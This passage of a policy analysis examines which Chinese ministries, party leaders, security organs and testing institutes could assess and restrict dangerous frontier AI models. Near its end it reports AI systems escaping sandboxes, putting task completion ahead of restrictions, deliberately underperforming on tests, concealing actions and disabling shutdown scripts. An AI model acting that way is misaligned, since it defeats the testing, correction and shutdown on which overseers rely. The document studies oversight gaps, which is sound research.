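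No public text attributes particular points to particular ministries, so the division of labour has to be inferred. The CAC probably supplied most of the passages on values, user consent, filing and controlling agents' behaviour, which resemble its earlier rules. The long list of uses resembles the NDRC's AI Plus work. MIIT is the most likely source of the passages on software tools, protocols that let agents communicate, and technical standards. The points on testing could have come from the CAC or MIIT.

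In the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development* (2026), a CAC official told the press that the opinions were a concrete step in carrying out AI Plus. The opinions are therefore both a security policy led by the CAC and part of a growth programme that the NDRC coordinates.

The clearest assignment of power is in point 11, under which the cyberspace authorities and the relevant regulators decide where agents may operate in sensitive sectors and key industries. They can require filing, testing and product recalls, as existing laws and standards allow. For everyday entertainment and office work, the opinions rely on companies to assess themselves and report information, and on platforms and industry bodies to keep order. The opinions name no enforcer for many of the other duties.

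| Duty in the opinions | Who is responsible |
|---|---|
| Decide where agents may operate in sensitive sectors | Cyberspace authorities with the relevant regulators |
| Keep agents within the limits a user has authorised | No enforcer named |
| Explore a system for evaluating agents' security | No body named |
| Share warnings about flaws in the software that agents depend on | No body named |
| Identify risks early, then intercept or block harmful behaviour | No body named |
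| Explore platforms that register agents and their identities | No body named |
| Coordinate the whole programme | CAC, NDRC and MIIT, with other relevant authorities |

The three issuers are supposed to form "a coordinated working mechanism", but the opinions do not put any of them in charge. The CAC would probably take on most of the unassigned security duties, because it signed first and has local offices, but it would still need a legal basis outside the opinions.

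A bank's agent is fairly easy to classify, because finance is a plausible sensitive sector. The CAC and the financial regulator would then decide together whether the agent could approve loans, and they could demand tests. A programming agent is harder to classify. The opinions encourage agents that handle the whole software development process, and one used in an ordinary office might qualify for the lighter regime even if its underlying model could find and exploit flaws in other people's systems. Officials could still classify it as high-risk, because the tiers depend on "potential impacts" as well as the setting, but point 11 does not make a model's measured abilities a trigger for that classification.

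Geopolitechs reads this as a deliberate choice of priorities. It finds that many Chinese experts consider American fears of runaway agents overstated, because people can limit an agent's computing power, spending and permissions, or turn it off. This argument is fair for an agent in a well-run company, but less reassuring for a highly capable agent that can get around the limits, as happened in the sandbox escapes of July and August 2026. The CAC warned about such escapes in September, so the official view may have changed since the three bodies wrote the opinions.

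### The leaders and their portfolios

Above the ministries, several senior leaders share responsibility for AI, and each approaches it differently. Sheehan and the Asia Society described these leaders' portfolios in mid-2026.

| Leader | Position | Role in party bodies | Main links to AI policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li Qiang | Premier | Vice-chair of the Central Financial and Economic Affairs Commission | Heads the State Council and so outranks its ministries |
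| Cai Qi | Fifth-ranking member of the Standing Committee and Xi's chief of staff | Chairs the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission and has a role in the Central National Security Commission | CAC, ideology and security |
| Ding Xuexiang | Sixth-ranking member of the Standing Committee and executive vice premier | Chairs the Central Science and Technology Commission | NDRC, MOST and public finance |
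| He Lifeng | Politburo member and vice premier | Runs the office of the Central Financial and Economic Affairs Commission | Finance, trade talks with the United States and informal ties to the NDRC |
| Zhang Guoqing | Politburo member and vice premier | No AI-related commission post reported | MIIT and SASAC |

Ding, at least, still held his posts and was still interested in AI in October 2026. At the launch of China National Data Group that month, he linked the company to opportunities in AI and told government departments to support it, according to Global Times' *China establishes National Data Group in Xiong'an* (2026).

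The NDRC's formal and personal ties are to different leaders. It formally belongs to Ding's portfolio, but He Lifeng was its vice-chair and then its chair from 2014 to 2022, and his protégé Zheng Shanjie now runs it. If Ding and He disagreed about AI, an outsider could not confidently predict whom the NDRC would follow. Sheehan thinks its ties to so many leaders are probably useful, but says he does not know their overall effect.

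Zhuang Rongwen, the head of the CAC, also directs the office of the cyberspace commission and is a deputy head of the Party's Propaganda Department. The Asia Society expects the CAC's warnings about AI to reach the top leadership quickly because Cai is directly above it.

Through MIIT and SASAC, Zhang influences computing infrastructure, factory automation and the procurement rules on whether state bodies may buy foreign AI chips. Decisions in these areas affect how many advanced models China can train and run, but nobody makes them primarily on safety grounds.

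The four commissions influence AI in different ways. The cyberspace commission's office is itself a regulator, so the commission's decisions can become rules fairly directly. The science and technology commission works more through funding and projects. The Asia Society describes it as finding promising local experiments and spreading them through MOST and provincial party committees. The financial and economic commission, which Xi chairs, oversees policy on growth. The Central National Security Commission could in principle treat a model as a threat to the state, but there is little public evidence of what part, if any, it has played in decisions about particular models. Some observers suspect that Xi divided the portfolios this way on purpose.

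### How Xi's instructions became ministry work

At a Politburo study session on 25 April 2025, Xi called for faster work on AI laws, policies and ethical norms, and for systems to monitor the technology, warn of risks and respond to emergencies. He also wanted AI development to use the "new national system", in which the Party mobilises ministries, companies and researchers behind a technological goal. Official accounts credit this system with China's progress in semiconductors and lunar exploration.

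MIIT responded within six weeks. At a leadership meeting on 3 June, the minister, Li Lecheng, presented the ministry's plans as a response to Xi's "important instructions" (Johnson, 2025, *Beijing Accelerates State-Led AI Mobilization Under Xi's 'New National System'*). Most of the plans were things MIIT would have been expected to want anyway, including more computing power, better industrial datasets, faster use of large models in manufacturing, new standards and tax incentives. The security measures included detecting synthetic media, setting ethical frameworks and overseeing technological risks.

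In August the State Council put Xi's three systems into the AI Plus plan. In December MIIT and seven other bodies agreed on the manufacturing opinions, and in May 2026 the CAC official cited the study session as background to the opinions on agents. After a single speech by Xi, the ministries had within about a year produced a national plan and two joint policies that drew on it or pursued the same goals.

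Johnson sees this as a coordinated mobilisation in which nominally private companies increasingly have to serve the Party's aims. The speed of the response and the repetition of Xi's phrases support that reading. But the same record also fits a looser process, in which each ministry attaches the leader's words to work within its own remit. MIIT found instructions about factories in the speech and the CAC found ones about control. Both could truthfully say they were carrying out Xi's wishes without having agreed on what to do about a dangerous model.

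The history of the three systems suggests that the looser account is at least partly right. Xi asked for monitoring, warning and emergency response systems in a speech in April 2025. The State Council asked for them again that August, and the Party leadership and the State Council included them in their joint guidelines in October 2026. Ministries may have built parts of them in the meantime. But the AI Plus plan did not say which ministry should run them, and no single candidate is the obvious choice. Monitoring a model's abilities requires technical staff, warnings require intelligence about threats, and an emergency response requires someone who can order a company to shut a system down.

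### What a commission can settle

A party commission is useful when ministries of equal rank disagree. Suppose the CAC wanted to test every agent that controls factory equipment, but MIIT thought this would slow the spread of AI in manufacturing. Under the opinions on agents, they are supposed to decide together, but if they couldn't agree, neither could overrule the other. The NDRC might broker a compromise, perhaps by limiting the tests to chemical plants and power stations, but its published mandate gives it no clear power to impose one.

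The leaders above the ministries could settle the matter by deciding that safety matters more than speed in this case, telling MIIT to cooperate, and making one ministry responsible for the result. They could also order a ministry to share information it would rather keep, or send a proposal to the State Council to give a new rule firmer legal support.

Commissions are much less suited to the details, because their members rely on others to tell them what a model can do. A commission can order an evaluation, but it depends on how good the evaluators are. If experts from the CAC and MIIT disagreed, senior politicians would have to choose between two technical reports, which is the clearest example of the expertise-authority gap.

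The hardest disputes would involve more than one commission. The CAC answers to Cai, while the NDRC answers formally to Ding and has ties to He. Cai ranks one place above Ding on the Standing Committee, but no public arrangement lets either man's commission direct the other's. Li Qiang could settle a dispute among the State Council's ministries and might be able to settle one between the CAC and the NDRC, though the CAC's party role complicates his position. If the two disagreed over whether to hold back a major Chinese model, the decision would probably have to go to the full Standing Committee or to Xi.

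## State security, the police and the military

The security organs would have an interest in almost any dispute over a dangerous model. The Ministry of State Security (MSS) collects intelligence and hunts foreign spies, the Ministry of Public Security (MPS) polices China's networks, and the People's Liberation Army (PLA) wants to use AI and to know how other armies use it. The Asia Society says all three have cyber expertise. Yet only the MPS signed the 2023 measures for generative AI, and none of the three signed the later joint documents on standards, government use, manufacturing and agents. Their influence has to come from older security laws or from private access to leaders, which outsiders can't observe.

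### What the MSS can demand from a developer

The MSS's legal powers over AI companies come mostly from general laws. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to assist intelligence work, and the Cybersecurity Law requires companies that run networks to give technical help to the police and the state security organs. *China's Zero-Day Pipeline*, by the US security company Recorded Future, also cites the Data Security Law and mentions strict penalties for non-compliance. An officer who asked a developer for its records, an engineer's time or a private copy of a model would probably get them.

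These laws do not require a model to pass a test before release. The MSS could use them to learn about a model, and perhaps to borrow it. To keep the model off the market, it would need to use another body's procedure or get an order from a higher authority.

A warning from the Ministry of State Security (MSS) can reach the leadership by at least two routes. The ministry reports to the Party's top political-legal body, according to *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026). That body also oversees the police and the courts. The Asia Society identifies a second route through Cai Qi, who has a role in the national security commission, and expects threat assessments from the security channels to move up quickly. Neither source describes how the leaders responded to an actual warning about a model.

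### Software flaws as a source of knowledge about models

The MSS's best-documented technical work concerns software vulnerabilities, which are flaws that an attacker can use to break in. Its 13th Bureau operates publicly as the China Information Technology Security Evaluation Centre. Adam Kozy (2022) testified to a US congressional commission that the bureau's links with vulnerability researchers had given the MSS better hacking tools. The centre oversees a national vulnerability database, through which researchers can earn money, certificates, honorary titles and easier access to government contracts.

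Some reporting of vulnerabilities is compulsory, but those reports go to the industry ministry, MIIT. The CAC, the MPS and MIIT issued regulations on vulnerabilities in July 2021 (Cary and Del Rosso, 2023, *Sleight of hand*). Article 7 gives suppliers two days to report flaws in their own products to MIIT. The regulations, reprinted in Atlantic Council's *Dragon Tails* (2022), limit what independent researchers may publish but only encourage them to report flaws. The Strategist's *How China is using network vulnerabilities to boost its cyber capabilities* and Recorded Future both describe a broader duty to report every flaw than the regulations impose.

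Outsiders have to infer how much of this information the MSS receives. The Strategist points to a government infographic that encourages companies to share flaws with the MSS database as well, and treats the ministry's access as a reasonable assumption. An older study, Recorded Future's *China’s Ministry of State Security Likely Influences National Network Vulnerability Publications*, found signs that the database held back serious flaws while the MSS judged whether its hackers could use them. The study is fairly good evidence about the database in the 2010s, but weaker evidence about what happens to flaws that AI models find now.

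A model that finds security flaws produces the information this system collects. Suppose a Chinese company's model found fifty flaws in the company's own products and fifty more in a foreign router. The company would have to report the first fifty to MIIT and might earn a reward for submitting the others to the MSS database. From these reports, officials could learn a good deal about the model's abilities without testing it.

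Something like this may already be happening with 360, a Chinese cybersecurity company. In April 2026 Insurance Journal (2026) reported that Eugenio Benincasa, a researcher at ETH Zurich, thought 360 was positioning itself as a competitor to Anthropic's Mythos and that its underlying abilities were maturing, even if it had overstated some of its claims. Two months later 360 unveiled two AI systems for security work. According to TechRadar's *Chinese cybersecurity company 360 unveils “China's version of Mythos”* (2026), the government had confirmed 105 of the flaws it had found, and the founder conceded a gap of 20 to 30 per cent with US models. So some part of the state is checking what such tools produce, though a confirmed flaw is little evidence of how much of the work a human expert did.

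The MSS also has its own uses for a model that is good at hacking. USCC's *China's Cyber Capabilities* (2022) found that the ministry conducts most of China's cyberespionage abroad. If a Chinese laboratory built the equivalent of Mythos, the MSS might want to stop the laboratory from publishing the weights but still want the model for itself. Its advice to leaders could then be technically well informed but a poor guide to public safety. This is an inference from the ministry's two jobs, and no public document shows how it weighs them.

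### Chen Yixin's article

On 13 September 2026, the CAC's magazine published an article on AI security by Chen Yixin, the minister of State Security. Bloomberg called it one of Beijing's most detailed warnings about the technology, in a report that The Business Times ran as *China spy chief warns of AI risks as Anthropic CEO urges brakes*. Chen's article begins with Xi Jinping's instructions. It treats innovation as "the primary driving force" and security as "the baseline requirement", in Cowhig's English translation in *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security* (2026). Chen then names six risks, which the financial news site JRJ set out at length.

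| Risk | Chen's examples |
|---|---|
| Political security | Deepfakes, AI-written posts and automated accounts that spread rumours |
| Cyber attack and defence | Models that speed up the search for flaws and the writing of malware |
| Spying and leaks | Foreign agencies' data-mining tools, Chinese users who put sensitive data into foreign AI products, and open-source agents that outsiders can hijack |
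| Technological monopoly | Trade blacklists, export controls and closed-source models |
| Social governance | Opaque algorithms, poisoned data and unclear responsibility for automated decisions |
| Warfare | Military uses of AI in the conflict between the United States, Israel and Iran |

Under the second heading, Chen cited two US models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber. He wrote that AI had brought cyber conflict into a phase of automated attack and defence, and that some countries and organisations could now find flaws in bulk and link them into complete attacks. Martin notes that Chen did not accuse anyone of using either model against China. Chen also left out China's own cyber operations. Western governments have issued similar warnings. Reports of new flaws had reached record levels by September, but Martin found no matching rise in attacks.

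Chen's list of six does not include loss of human control. The following day, the CAC released a new version of its AI safety framework, which made loss of control a core risk. Bloomberg interprets Chen as seeing AI mainly in terms of political control, technological sovereignty and foreign threats, and the list supports that interpretation. However, an intelligence minister could be expected to write about foreign enemies, and Chen published in the CAC's own magazine. His ministry and the CAC may simply each be describing the part of the problem it is responsible for.

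Chen's proposals are more relevant to who is in charge. According to United Daily News, he put the Party's leadership first, including its control of the internet and data. He then asked for a mechanism that works across fields and departments, and a supervision platform to monitor risks and give early warnings. Lianhe Zaobao adds that he wanted officials to publish regular guidance for companies and government departments. China Daily reports that he also called for stronger security reviews and specific laws on AI research, development, application and oversight. A law on research could cover models that developers have not yet offered to the public, which the 2023 measures do not cover.

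Chen does not say in any of these accounts who should run the platform or lead the mechanism. The CAC, the MSS and the economic planners could each make a case for doing so. His article also suggests he finds the present arrangements inadequate, because a minister who could already arrange all this privately would have less reason to ask for it in print.

### The police and the graded protection system

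The MPS's 11th Bureau, also called the Cybersecurity Protection Bureau, supervises the security of companies' networks. Its main instrument is the graded protection system, which predates all of China's AI rules and has its legal basis in the Cybersecurity Law.

An organisation grades each of its computer systems from one to five, according to the harm that would follow if someone damaged it. Damage to a level-one system would harm only particular people or companies, while damage to a level-five system would cause exceptionally grave harm to national security. The organisation must file any system at level two or above with the police. At level three or above, it must also have a licensed assessor check the system, normally every year. The police can inspect the system and order the organisation to fix any problems they find.

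A developer might file its training cluster at level three. Assessors would then check who can log in, what records the company keeps, and whether an intruder on one machine could reach the others. These checks suit a frontier laboratory, because a thief could copy the weights and an agent could escape through a badly configured network. The grading system applies whether or not the public can use the model, so the police may have grounds to enter a laboratory that has filed nothing with the CAC.

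The grade's weakness is that it measures only what would happen if someone attacked the cluster, not what the model could do to other people's computers. A laboratory could therefore pass every inspection while training a model that can hack into power stations. The MPS could try to add model abilities to the assessment, but its inspectors would need a way to test them. The Asia Society says the MPS is paying more attention to AI-related flaws and deployment risks, but doubts that China's technical institutes have the links with police units needed to test models under controlled or classified conditions.

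The Cybersecurity Law makes the CAC the overall coordinator of network security and leaves the MPS and MIIT to supervise within their own remits. The 2021 regulations on vulnerabilities divide a single subject among all three. The CAC handles overall coordination, and companies report flaws to MIIT. Anyone who wants to publish details of a flaw during a major event in China needs the consent of the MPS, as Intrinsec's *China vulnerabilities as a strategic resource* (2024) explains.

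If an AI agent escaped from a Chinese laboratory and broke into a hospital's network, the police could open a criminal case and inspect the laboratory under graded protection. The CAC could treat the escape as the "operational loss of control" named in its May 2026 policy. Emergency-response teams with ties to MIIT and the MPS already help the CAC with its filing system and would probably help respond. The police would be best placed to seize the computers, and the CAC would know more about the models from the company's filings, but neither could order the other to hand over what it had.

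### The military's separate chain

Because Xi chairs the Central Military Commission, a military assessment of a model can reach him without passing through the State Council or Cai Qi. The Asia Society calls this a parallel channel. The Central Military Commission's own science and technology commission, which is separate from the Party's civilian one, watches for commercial breakthroughs that the armed forces could use.

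Much of this monitoring happens locally. In 2018 the military set up rapid response groups to find promising technology in commercial companies and connect it to military users. The groups have been visibly active in Chongqing, Xi'an and Shenzhen. If a Shenzhen start-up built a model that planned routes for drone swarms, the local group could introduce the company to a military buyer and send a report to Beijing. The groups help the PLA find out about frontier AI, but the Asia Society does not describe them as having any power to inspect a company or hold back its product. They probably persuade companies mainly with money.

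The PLA also has direct experience of software that finds flaws on its own. China had held at least seven contests between automated hacking programs when Georgetown University's CSET published its study *Robot Hacking Games*. A team from the PLA's National University of Defense Technology won the first, in 2017. By 2019 the military was running contests itself, and by 2021 a laboratory under its Equipment Development Department had hosted one. CSET concluded that the PLA was well placed to evaluate the best tools and recruit the best people. Those programs were far less general than today's models, but officers who spent years scoring them should find it easier than most officials to judge a model's hacking ability.

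In 2022 the USCC described the military's Strategic Support Force as central to Chinese cyberwarfare. Xi dissolved the force in April 2024, and a new Cyberspace Force took over its cyber work.

Purges have disrupted the leadership further. In January 2026 the defence ministry announced an investigation of Zhang Youxia, the senior vice-chair of the Central Military Commission. In March the name of Liu Guozhi, who ran the military's science and technology commission from 2016 to 2021, disappeared from the Chinese Academy of Sciences' list of academicians. The local groups seem to have kept working, according to open records consulted by the Asia Society. The purges may do more harm at the top, where somebody has to decide which reports are worth Xi's time and officers may now hesitate to send him bad news. Outsiders have no good way to check either possibility.

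### Military exemptions and human control

Civilian AI rules largely do not cover the armed forces. The 2023 measures apply to services for the mainland public, so they exclude models the PLA runs on its own networks. The Cybersecurity Law and the Data Security Law leave the protection of military networks and military data to the Central Military Commission. A company that sold one model to both the public and the army would have to file the public chatbot with the CAC, but the filing would not cover the army's version.

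The public commitments on human control come from diplomats and national leaders. In a 2021 position paper for United Nations talks on conventional weapons, China called on governments to keep the relevant weapon systems under human control. The 2024 statement by Presidents Biden and Xi covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither text specifies for PLA officers who must approve a target that a model has suggested, or when to switch off an autonomous drone. Under the CAC's policy on agents, users should keep the final decision, but the policy is civilian and gives the CAC no authority over military units.

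The PLA may have detailed internal rules on these matters, but armies seldom publish such rules, and the PLA is more secretive than most. Any such rules would be important to understand if, as Chen wrote, AI was moving from a supporting role on the battlefield to a leading one.

### Whether the security organs hold a veto

Because the security organs are secretive and close to the leadership, one might suspect that they can block any decision on AI they dislike. With a full veto, the MSS, for example, could, without asking anyone senior, stop a company from releasing a model that the CAC, the planners and MIIT all wanted released.

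China's cybersecurity review comes closest to a written version of this power. The current procedure dates from 2022 and gives the MSS and the MPS seats on a panel of thirteen bodies, whose office is at the CAC. The panel reviews purchases by operators of critical infrastructure and data handling by online platforms when either could endanger national security. If its members disagree, the case goes to a longer special review, and the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission has to approve the result. An MSS objection can therefore delay a case and escalate it, but the party commission makes the final decision. The procedure would also apply to a frontier model only indirectly, perhaps when a power company wanted to buy it.

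The security organs can put strong pressure on companies when the leadership backs them. In July 2021, officers from the MSS and the MPS joined an inspection at the offices of Didi, a ride-hailing company that had just listed its shares in New York against officials' wishes. A similar inspection would deter most AI developers from releasing a model. But the CAC led the Didi case, and the inspectors were enforcing a decision that several bodies shared.

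The best-known interventions in AI have also gone through civilian procedures. The CAC's unfinished rules held back chatbots in 2023, and the foreign investment review office stopped the sale of Manus in 2026. The MSS could have prompted either decision in private. A hidden veto is very hard to disprove because a successful private objection would leave the same public record as no objection.

The security organs probably have a strong voice, and something close to a veto over individual companies, in cases that they can present as espionage or a threat to the state. The evidence that they have a veto over AI policy in general is much thinner. Chinese developers have kept publishing their models' weights even though the MSS has obvious reasons to worry about software that anyone can download and use for hacking, which counts against such a veto. The MSS may have objected and lost, or it may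 have decided that the foreign influence China gains from these models is worth the risk. Outsiders can't tell which without seeing the advice that Chen and the generals send to Xi.

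## Who can test a frontier model

Before anyone in Beijing could restrict a dangerous model, someone would have to find out that it was dangerous. Besides being able to question the model, testers need the equipment to run it, saved copies from different stages of its training, and a view of what happens inside it as it works, as the technology analyst Paul Triolo explains in *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026). They also have to know how safety training has changed the model's abilities and whether the test questions leaked into its training data.

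Several Chinese institutes have people who can do at least some of the work of testing a frontier model. In 2024 some of these institutes were competing to become the national AI safety institute, but the government instead backed a network with no testers of its own.

### The contest to become China's safety institute

In November 2023, at a summit at Bletchley Park in England, the British and US governments announced the first AI safety institutes, public bodies that test advanced models and study their risks. China attended and signed the summit's declaration, which warned of possible catastrophic harm. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) reports that some of the country's leading AI scientists and policy advisers then wanted an institute of their own.

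The idea of a Chinese AI safety institute came up in public in June 2024, when several Chinese speakers at a conference in Beijing welcomed it. A month later the Party's leadership held its Third Plenum, which set economic and social policy for the next five years. The plenum adopted the goal of an "AI safety supervision and regulation system" without specifying which risks the system should cover. The decision listed the goal alongside pandemics and cybersecurity, while the official explanation mentioned jobs, privacy and the norms of international relations. Some people took the decision as a sign that the leaders might support an institute, although supervising AI does not necessarily require a new one.

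Several groups then seemed to be competing for the role. New institutions opened in Beijing and Shanghai, and people set up websites claiming to represent a Chinese safety institute. Zeng Yi, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, had announced a "Chinese AI Safety Network" in June. In September he showed a slide at the United Nations about a network with a slightly different name, and he later led the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, which plays a similar role for the city. Singer and colleagues interviewed dozens of people, but their account of this period relies partly on rumour and doesn't establish which officials backed which group.

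The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) launched in February 2025 at an event alongside the AI summit in Paris. Its Chinese name more accurately describes it as a network. Canada, France and India had also given the job to groups of existing organisations. Forming a network meant the government didn't have to choose one bidder, but it also meant that none of them became the national tester.

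### What CnAISDA does and does not do

The association's members include Tsinghua University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) and two research bodies under the industry ministry, MIIT. One, CAICT, tests AI systems. The other, the China Center for Information Industry Development, has done little work on AI. Singer and colleagues suggest it may provide administrative support, or represent industry's interests among people who mostly worry about safety.

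Tsinghua is the centre of the network, which uses the university's address and phone number. Andrew Yao, a Tsinghua computer scientist and China's only Turing Award winner, told a Shanghai conference in 2024 that humanity would certainly be eliminated if it did nothing about AI. Xue Lan, also at Tsinghua, advises the State Council. Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, has been the association's main public voice. The members therefore have good access to officials and seem sincerely worried about catastrophic risks.

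CnAISDA does not test models. Its main job is to represent China in discussions with foreign institutes, and it also advises the government. In mid-2025 it had no dedicated staff, no budget of its own and no website in Chinese. The British institute, by comparison, started with £50 million a year and has more than 100 full-time staff. CnAISDA's launch document called for warning thresholds for models that could threaten humanity and for ways to stop dangerous models from spreading, but it did not give the association any means of applying these ideas to a Chinese company.

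The association is linked to the economic planners at the NDRC, but the nature of the link is unclear. Singer and colleagues thought in June 2025 that the NDRC might be its government sponsor. *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, a shorter article by the same authors in AI Frontiers, reports that an NDRC official has since publicly confirmed that the association has government backing. This supports the Asia Society's later report that CnAISDA comes under the NDRC, but it doesn't prove that the NDRC runs the association.

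CnAISDA comes closest to a domestic role in its work on voluntary commitments. In December 2024, an industry alliance managed by CAICT published safety commitments signed by 17 companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent. They closely followed the commitments that developers from several countries had made in Seoul that May, which included setting thresholds for dangerous risks. CnAISDA reissued the Chinese commitments in July 2025 with slightly more emphasis on frontier risks, but DeepSeek did not sign the new version. AI Frontiers found that none of the Chinese companies that signed the Seoul commitments had fulfilled them.

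The association may since have lost some of its importance. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* predicted that a new world AI organisation would replace it as China's main vehicle for AI safety governance. The association was still active in July 2026, when Triolo saw it at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, and he thought its members' work had matured considerably.

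### CAICT and the Shanghai AI Laboratory

CAICT has evaluated other organisations' AI systems since 2018. Its Fangsheng platform checks a model's outputs for problems including gender bias, violent content and offences against "public order and morality". *Chinese AISI Counterparts* (Elmgren and Guest, 2024) reports that the platform also appears to check for "appeals for rights" and "anti-human inclinations", which may reflect concern about AI escaping human control. CAICT published the first round of results in April 2024.

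These tests examine what a model says and reveal little about its hacking ability. CAICT also depends on companies' cooperation. Companies probably take part because they can show customers a good score, and a company that expected a bad score could stay away. In a January 2026 report, CAICT said that testing AI for safety was getting harder.

The Shanghai AI Laboratory is probably the most capable tester in China. This state-backed research institute trains its own large models, so its engineers know how such models behave at each stage of development. Its OpenCompass platform covers hundreds of benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks for comparing models. Its SALAD-Bench tool tests whether a model will help with biological, chemical or cyber weapons and whether it will manipulate people.

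In July 2025 the laboratory and the research group Concordia AI published a framework for managing frontier risks and an analysis of Chinese and foreign models based on it. Their work covered risks that Chinese testers had mostly neglected, such as strategic deception by models and the spread of weapons of mass destruction. They used Inspect, a testing program from the British institute. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, thought the results showed Chinese testing moving closer to British and American practice, both in the risks tested and in the methods used.

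Despite these skills, the laboratory would be an awkward choice for national tester. As Triolo points out, it develops models, receives government support and has a commercial side, so it would have to judge its own competitors. He finds little public evidence that it can legally require Alibaba or DeepSeek to hand over an unreleased model, or that its findings automatically affect a regulator's decision. If it discovered that a rival's model could attack power stations, it could publish the result or warn an official, but somebody else would have to act.

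### Beijing's researchers, CNCERT and TC260

Zeng's Beijing institute appears to evaluate Chinese models too. According to Triolo, its ForesightSafety Bench covers autonomous agents, scientific uses of AI, robots, and catastrophic and existential risks. The institute's work is closer to the concerns of foreign safety institutes than CAICT's question sets are. But it is a municipal body with no publicly known power over developers.

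Triolo sees a sensible division of labour beginning to form, in which Shanghai builds the testing tools and Beijing works out which risks to test for and why. This fairly describes the two cities' strengths, but their work overlaps more than Triolo suggests. BAAI in Beijing runs its own testing platform, FlagEval, and CAICT has one called Fangsheng. None of these organisations can tell the others which tests to run or whose results count.

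CNCERT is China's national emergency-response centre for computer networks. Digital Policy Alert's *National Cybersecurity Standardisation Technical Committee adopted the Artificial Intelligence Safety Governance Framework* lists it alongside TC260, the cybersecurity standards committee, as an issuer of the framework's 2025 version. If an AI agent attacked a hospital network, CNCERT would be an obvious place to send the incident for analysis. There is much less public evidence that it evaluates frontier models before an incident occurs.

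TC260 writes the security requirements that companies use when they prepare a filing for the CAC, which gives the committee more practical influence than the laboratories have. It has not always used that influence to address frontier risks. An early draft of the requirements mentioned "long-term risks", including deception by AI and the production of biological weapons. Elmgren and Guest found that when TC260 began turning the requirements into a more authoritative national standard, its first draft left those risks out.

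| Body | Method | Access to models | Published results | Legal power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAICT | Scores outputs for content, bias and hostile attitudes | Companies that take part | First Fangsheng round, April 2024 | None known of its own, but belongs to MIIT |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | Hundreds of benchmarks, plus tests of frontier risks | Full for its own models, good for open weights, limited for rivals' closed models | Risk analysis of Chinese and foreign models, July 2025 | Little evidence of any |
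| Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance | Benchmark for agents, science, robots and catastrophic risks | Terms not publicly clear | ForesightSafety Bench | None known |
| CNCERT | Responds to network incidents, with little known about its model tests | Not publicly clear | Little public evidence | No known power over model releases |
| TC260 | Writes criteria and guidance | Does not need it | Standards and frameworks, without scores for models | Indirect, through the CAC's filing process |

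### How far open weights help the testers

Chinese testers have an advantage over many of their foreign colleagues because many of China's best models have open weights, so a laboratory can study a model's inner workings without asking the developer. A private company, Fangcun AI, has published an independent assessment of DeepSeek's version 4.1. It found large safety improvements over earlier versions, but also cases in which the model put finishing a task ahead of the restrictions on it, according to Global Times' *Chinese AI firm Fangcun urges greater attention to AI safety*. Fangcun sells safety products, so it has an interest in finding problems, but other researchers can check its results on the same weights.

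The disadvantage of testing open-weight models is that outsiders get the weights on the day of release, when the developer can no longer recall them. After testing a model, they can warn users or help people prepare defences, but they can't stop it from spreading. Outsiders usually have to test closed models through the developer's service, with its safety filters on, so they may badly underestimate what the models could do without the filters.

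Foreigners can download the weights too. The British institute reported the sandbox escape by Moonshot's Kimi K3 in August 2026. No public procedure required Chinese laboratories to look for this behaviour, though one may have found it earlier and told officials privately.

Developers could run more of these tests themselves. Alvin Graylin, who also attended the Shanghai conference, reports that Chinese frontier laboratories generally treat safety as compliance with rules. His contacts near the regulators said that "safety" still mainly meant controlling information. Several people also told him that US chip controls make testing worse, because a company short of computing power will skimp on it. The argument is plausible, but it also suits people who want the controls lifted, and a company with more chips might use them to train a larger model instead.

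Graylin and Triolo attended the same conference, but Graylin's account is gloomier. Triolo spent much of his time on the safety institutes, where he found that thinking had changed a great deal in a year, while Graylin mostly described companies and regulators. The two accounts can both be right, and together they suggest that frontier testing has improved most in the organisations with the least power over whether a model is released.

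### Three versions of the safety framework

TC260 has tried to give all these organisations a common list of risks. Under the CAC's guidance, it has published an AI Safety Governance Framework every September since 2024. The first, *AI Safety Governance Framework Version 1.0* (2024), was meant to promote consensus and coordinated work on AI safety, according to its introduction. It divided risks into those inherent in the technology and those that arise from its use. Besides bias and misinformation, it covered frontier risks, including easier access to biological and chemical weapons and the loss of human control.

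SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* explains that version 2.0, published in September 2025, refined the risk categories and added principles for grading risks by severity. It also placed more emphasis on indirect effects, such as those on jobs and ethics. Loss of control was one of many risks listed in the 2024 version, and preventing it became one of the framework's governing principles in 2025. Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai AI Laboratory called the change a "major leap" in a commentary on the CAC's website, according to China Daily.

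The second version also recommended a system for assessing AI safety. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) considered this one of the document's most notable proposals, but warned that the science of measuring AI risks was immature in China and everywhere else. A regulator can order a test more easily than it can determine whether a model that passes is safe.

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) describes models that recognised a test and deliberately did worse, or concealed what they had done, to get a more favourable result. Other models refused to stop working when told to, and changed or disabled the script that would have shut them down. Others broke out of their test environment to improve their scores and got into real systems outside. TC260 attributes these cases to industry reports and concludes that such behaviour makes safety tests less reliable.

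Platforms like Fangsheng face a serious difficulty because a model that knows it is being tested may give harmless answers, and more capable models are likely to be better at this. Testers would need to watch what the model does over long tasks and examine its internal workings, which requires access that outside laboratories often lack.

Version 3.0 also adds a warning in its preface that AI has begun to improve itself and that the speed and direction of this process might escape human control. It has new categories for agents, robots, and damage to cybersecurity, the last of which includes agents that decide to attack a system while carrying out a legitimate task. In the appendix on agents, TC260 recommends giving each agent its own identity and the fewest permissions it needs, and having a person approve its high-risk actions, according to a commentary on the Korean news site OhmyNews.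 The framework also lists foreign export controls among the risks to AI safety, because they can interrupt the supply of chips and software.

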